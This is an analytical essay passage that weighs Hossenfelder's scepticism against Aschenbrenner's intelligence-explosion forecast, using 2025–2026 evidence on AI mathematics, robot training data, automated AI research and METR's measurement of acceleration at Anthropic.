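Mathematics provides the clearest examples of AI producing knowledge that was not in its training text. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, and most of the others were general proofs. Of all the results, 42% came with complete computer-checked proofs. OpenAI soon withdrew three results.

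The release shows that a shortage of human text won't necessarily stop AI from going beyond what people have written, though it's unclear which part of the model's training made this possible. But a proof doesn't require measuring the world, so these results don't affect Hossenfelder's claim about the physical world.

Hossenfelder expected AGI to find unused insights in the scientific literature, including the solution to a hard mathematical problem that someone in another field had already solved. Something close to this happened in October 2025, when OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to search for work on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It found published solutions to ten problems that an online catalogue still listed as open. An OpenAI executive announced them as new solutions, but Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue, explained that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution.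 The case supports her prediction on a small scale with a model well short of AGI. A neglected drug would be harder to confirm because someone would still have to test it on patients.

### What robots learn from

Robots have no equivalent of the web to learn from. For this reason, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), a paper on a model for controlling robots, describes scaling up robot training as fundamentally different from training on web data. Developers have begun to fill the gap by recording people.

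| Study (2026) | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| *EgoScale* | First-person video of people using their hands | Over 20,000 hours |
| *HumanScale* | First-person video | Up to 5,000 hours |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | Movements recorded with portable devices, without robots | Over 100,000 hours |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | First-person video | 100 to 50,000 hours |

In *EgoScale* (2026), the model predicted human hand movements better with more video, and better predictions were associated with better performance on real robots. *HumanScale* (2026) found that first-person video could work better than recordings of real robots for pretraining, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off at 5,000 hours. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) extends such tests to ten times as much video.

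A person has been awake for about 100,000 hours by the age of 17. A thousand people recording for eight hours a day could produce that many hours of recordings in 13 working days. Hossenfelder is right that human work is slow, but many people can record at once. Companies already pay for such recordings. 姚 describes how the start-up Mecka AI recruits ordinary people to wear sensors and film themselves making coffee or repairing appliances.

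In the plan as Hossenfelder presents it, robots must go out and collect the data that AI needs, which is circular if capable robots themselves depend on better AI. Recording people also weakens this circularity, because people with cameras can collect much of the data before capable robots exist.

Human recordings can't supply all the data robots need. *EgoScale* needed a small amount of matched human and robot data to transfer skills to a robot, and the other projects also train on robot tasks after training on the human recordings. *EgoScale* leaves better long-term planning, combining skills in new ways and performing new tasks without practice to future work. Hossenfelder has a point about what footage leaves out, since ordinary video doesn't directly record weight or the force of a grip, but she seems to have underestimated how much a robot can learn from it.

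### Unwritten working knowledge

Companies are also buying records of how people do office work. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that a record of every step in a complex job done across several programs can sell for about 10,000 yuan. Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full-time to make training data. Some suppliers cheat. The article describes orders in which only 5% of the data was careful work and the rest was padding.

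The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, partially tests whether models have picked up such knowledge. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

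A client's brief rarely explains how to do the job, so a good result usually depends on standards and habits that professionals seldom write down. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months suggests that models can acquire much of this knowledge or find other ways to do the work. But the projects involve only computer work, and Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly six in ten.

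## Whether automated research leads to explosive progress

AI research is also computer work, and in the second chapter of his essay Aschenbrenner argues that automating it could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude, into about a year. Hossenfelder rejects this step of his argument.

### The feedback loop

Aschenbrenner starts by estimating how many automated researchers the world's chips could run. He expects tens of millions of AI chips by 2027 (counted in A100s, an older Nvidia model), each costing about $1 an hour. At 2024 prices, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens from GPT-4 Turbo, so 30 million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He assumes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which makes a trillion tokens an hour equal to the thinking of roughly 200 million people. He sets half the chips aside for experiments,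 which leaves enough for 100 million automated researchers working day and night.

A company could also run fewer copies of a model at higher speed. By one estimate Aschenbrenner cites, it could replace 125 copies with one that thinks 25 times as fast. If the copies start at five times human speed, 100 million of them could be replaced with about a million working at over 100 times human speed. In 2024, a leading AI company had a few hundred people doing AI research.

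The automated researchers would look for better algorithms, which would make the next models smarter and reduce the computing power needed to run them. The same chips could then run more and better researchers, who would find the next improvements sooner. Aschenbrenner assumes that a million times the research effort would speed up progress by a factor of ten, which he considers conservative.

The headcount is very rough because it assumes that a model as good as a researcher would cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo. If it took 10,000 tokens to match a minute of human thought, the 100 million would shrink to 1 million. That would still be thousands of times a company's research staff, so the forecast depends less on the headcount than on how much each extra researcher can add. *Situational Awareness Summarized—Part 2*, a reader's summary on LessWrong, notes that so many copies might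 waste much of their effort on communication and duplicate work. It also calls a tenfold speed-up "oddly specific" and questions why the bottlenecks would stop it there.

### The bottlenecks

| Possible bottleneck | Aschenbrenner's answer |
|---|---|
| Too little computing power for experiments | Automated researchers would use it at least ten times as well |
| Parts of the job that AI can't yet do | These would delay full automation by a couple of years |
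| A limit to how efficient algorithms can become | 25 more OOMs are impossible, but 5 should be possible |
| Ideas get harder to find, so extra researchers only maintain the old pace | A million-fold increase in effort is far more than that would take |
| Returns diminish, so the burst soon fizzles out | So large a boost would still bring many OOMs first |

Aschenbrenner bases the last two answers on a rough calculation. Algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years, while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. If the number of automated researchers grows in step with efficiency, a 100-fold improvement produces 100 times as many of them. The next 100-fold improvement would need only ten times as many, so the process would sustain itself.

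But the calculation attributes the whole gain to people. By Aschenbrenner's own count, computing power also grew about 100-fold in those four years, and researchers used some of it to test their ideas. A loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth in computing power.

Aschenbrenner calls computing power the most important bottleneck. Researchers test ideas by training models, and automated researchers would have no more chips for this than human ones, but he argues that they would need fewer. They could test ideas on small models, much as the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and pointless runs could cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. Automated researchers who had studied every past experiment could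 also predict many results without running the test, and each gain in efficiency would free up chips for more experiments.

Aschenbrenner credits the best counterargument to his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet about a thousand people inside the companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that few of them are good enough, that most weren't working on language models, and that they don't know what the companies know. He adds that Google DeepMind is rumoured to have far more computing power for experiments than OpenAI without being far ahead in algorithms. These replies are reasonable, though the last depends on a rumour, and they show only that computing power isn't the sole explanation.

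This would have been a stronger argument for Hossenfelder than the ones she used, because it applies to the research itself and doesn't depend on how fast anyone can build robots. Its strength depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power matter equally. With a fixed number of chips, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and a tenfold pace takes 100 times. A million times the labour would allow a 1,000-fold pace, ignoring that ideas get harder to find. In this model, scarce computing power greatly slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

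The model assumes, however, that more thought can always make up for fewer experiments. If some questions can be answered only by training a large AI model for three months, even a million researchers will have to wait three months for the answers. Aschenbrenner suggests doing only a handful of large runs, or using one of the five orders of magnitude to shorten them to days. Nobody had tested this in 2024, and his tenfold figure remains a guess.

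### Mines, factories and permits

This research loop runs in software, on chips that already exist. The industrial explosion comes later in Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expects superintelligence to solve robotics, which he considers mainly a problem of algorithms. AI would at first direct human workers in factories, and robots would later replace them. Today, each machine added to an economy raises output by less than the one before because the number of workers barely grows. Robots would remove that limit, and he thinks output could then grow by 30% a year or more.

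Most of Hossenfelder's objections concern this stage. In Nautilus, she asks what the robots will build their factories from. She thinks the plan is circular if other robots must mine the materials and those robots come from factories made of the same materials. Her point about components also applies here, and she concludes that a huge robot workforce would require "changing the entire world economy".

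The circular dependence between mines and factories isn't a fault in itself, since miners already use machines made from mined metal. The speed of growth depends on how long a set of mines and factories takes to produce a second set, which neither writer estimates. Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation and public resistance would slow progress. Hossenfelder's figure of decades is a guess, but she has good reason to expect delay if every part of an economy must expand at once.

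However, neither a copper shortage nor a planning authority can delay a change to a training algorithm. Hossenfelder's objections apply to the software loop only insofar as it depends on the supply of chips and electricity. So an AI could still improve extremely fast while construction stays as slow as ever. It's unclear whether she would call that an intelligence explosion, because when she rejects the idea, she describes it as bringing rapid progress in "society overall".

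### The record of failed predictions

Hossenfelder ends her article with three predictions that failed. In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon speculated that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In the 1970s, another pioneer, Marvin Minsky, thought human-level machine intelligence was a few years away. In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that the technological singularity, an older name for the intelligence explosion, would occur within 30 years.

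Simon and Minsky predicted AI that matches humans, which Hossenfelder herself expects soon. If their failed predictions count against Aschenbrenner's date for AGI, they also count against her forecast. Of the three, only Vinge predicted an intelligence explosion. His 30 years ended in 2023 without a singularity, so he was wrong on that wording. But he wrote in the same essay that he would be surprised if the singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date hasn't passed.

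A record like this is a good reason to distrust a confident date, especially from people who work in the field, but it can't show which step of a new argument is wrong. Three forecasts chosen because they failed are also weak evidence of how often such forecasts fail, and any event that eventually happens will have had people predicting it too early.

Aschenbrenner, in turn, lists sceptics who were wrong. In 2021, GPT-3 scored about 5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Professional forecasters expected modest gains, but the best model reached 50% within a year, and by 2024 scores were above 90%. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029, but GPT-4 got one about two months later. Aschenbrenner concludes that people who trusted the trend lines made better predictions than people who expected progress to stall.

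Aschenbrenner chose his examples as selectively as Hossenfelder chose hers, but he has measured trends, which Simon and Minsky lacked. These trends support his forecast up to AGI. They can't support the explosion in the same way, because algorithms that improve by 5 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5 would break the trend.

Defenders of an explosion can accept Hossenfelder's other historical example, the slow planning at CERN. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, name high-energy physics as a field where AI would speed up progress less, because the experiments are slow and expensive.

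### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, researchers at the think tank Forethought, go further than Aschenbrenner in explaining how better AI would speed up the rest of science. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply is growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year the computing power for running models grows 2.5-fold and running a model takes a tenth as much of it. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. Once AI research effort matches human effort, the total will grow far faster than it ever has.

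They calculate that research effort would have to grow about 1,000-fold in ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows 10 million-fold, even though power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and there is no software feedback loop. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

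The scenario thus incorporates part of Hossenfelder's point about energy. But it still assumes 1,000 times as much computing power for running models after ten years, and someone would have to build and power those chips. Without that growth, the 10 million-fold increase falls to 10,000-fold, which is exactly the stated requirement. The assumption that a factor of ten is a large enough allowance for experiments matters even more, because Hossenfelder argues that the physical world slows things down by much more than that.

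They also count progress across all fields, so many results in mathematics and computer science could make up for little progress in medicine. A century of progress measured this way might change daily life much less than the last century did, which would fit Hossenfelder's view well.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious than Aschenbrenner about the software loop itself. They give a roughly even chance that it would make progress accelerate. For that to happen, doubling the research effort must at least double the software's performance, many times over. If the first automated researchers double the performance of their successors, but those successors manage only a factor of 1.5, progress starts to slow right away.

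In September 2026, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) warned that the loop might be strong enough to cause an explosion, which could compress years of progress into months. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark are among those who wrote it. The group wants governments to place auditors inside AI companies and develop ways to slow the process. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity and cited tentative extrapolations in which AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

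*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the calculation behind the warning. Studies of three areas of AI research put the return on research effort at about 1.2 to 1.9, where a value above 1 means the loop accelerates. If AI research were fully automated and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Both conditions are demanding, and the paper is a warning about what could happen, whereas Aschenbrenner calls a rapid explosion his "mainline expectation".

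Ramez Naam, a technology writer who is usually an optimist, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. He argues that each step forward takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace. He still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

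Naam's essay makes Hossenfelder's conclusion more plausible without relying on mines or permits. But his claim that there were no signs of acceleration soon looked weaker. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, called himself agnostic. In his introduction, he doubted that the dispute mattered much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

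### How much faster research has become

The best measurement appeared six weeks after Naam's essay, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details of METR's investigation inside the company. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

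The figure comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

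METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders must take much of this on trust. The finding is also narrower than some coverage suggested. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR was uncertain how far benchmark gains carry over to the real world. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

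If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to three times as fast, because computing power also contributes to capabilities. In her model, this takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began, so she puts the current figure at about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

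In September, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, with people giving only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the exact percentage is doubtful, but the ratings would have to be very inaccurate to explain the whole increase.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would speed up by only 35%. The tasks that still need people would limit the overall speed, which is the bottleneck Aschenbrenner describes. The larger speed-up that Cotra infers is possible because AI also helps people with the other 74%.

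None of this amounts to an explosion yet. At double the old pace, a decade of progress takes five years, whereas Aschenbrenner forecasts that it will take one. An explosion also requires the speed-up to keep growing. If it stayed at a factor of two, progress would be faster but no longer accelerating, and Cotra notes that AI must help more and more to maintain the new pace as ideas get harder to find. But she also calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. One year of data isn't enough to tell which will happen. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

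The measurements fit the slower of Aschenbrenner's two schedules, in which AI speeds up research work by a factor of 1.5 to 2 in 2026 or 2027, by more than 3 a year later, and by more than 10 in 2028 or 2029. The first speedup has arrived on time. It required no robot factories, and nothing in Hossenfelder's argument suggested it wouldn't happen.

### Hossenfelder's 2025 video

In June 2025 Hossenfelder released a video called "AI's 'Intelligence Explosion' Is Coming. Here's What That Means." The title doesn't establish that she changed her mind, though it sounds like a reversal. It gives no date, so it is compatible with her article's closing line, which disputed only how near the explosion was. It is harder to reconcile with her earlier statement that she didn't believe the explosion would happen at all. She was still concerned about energy and returned to the subject in her later video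 about a wall in 2026.
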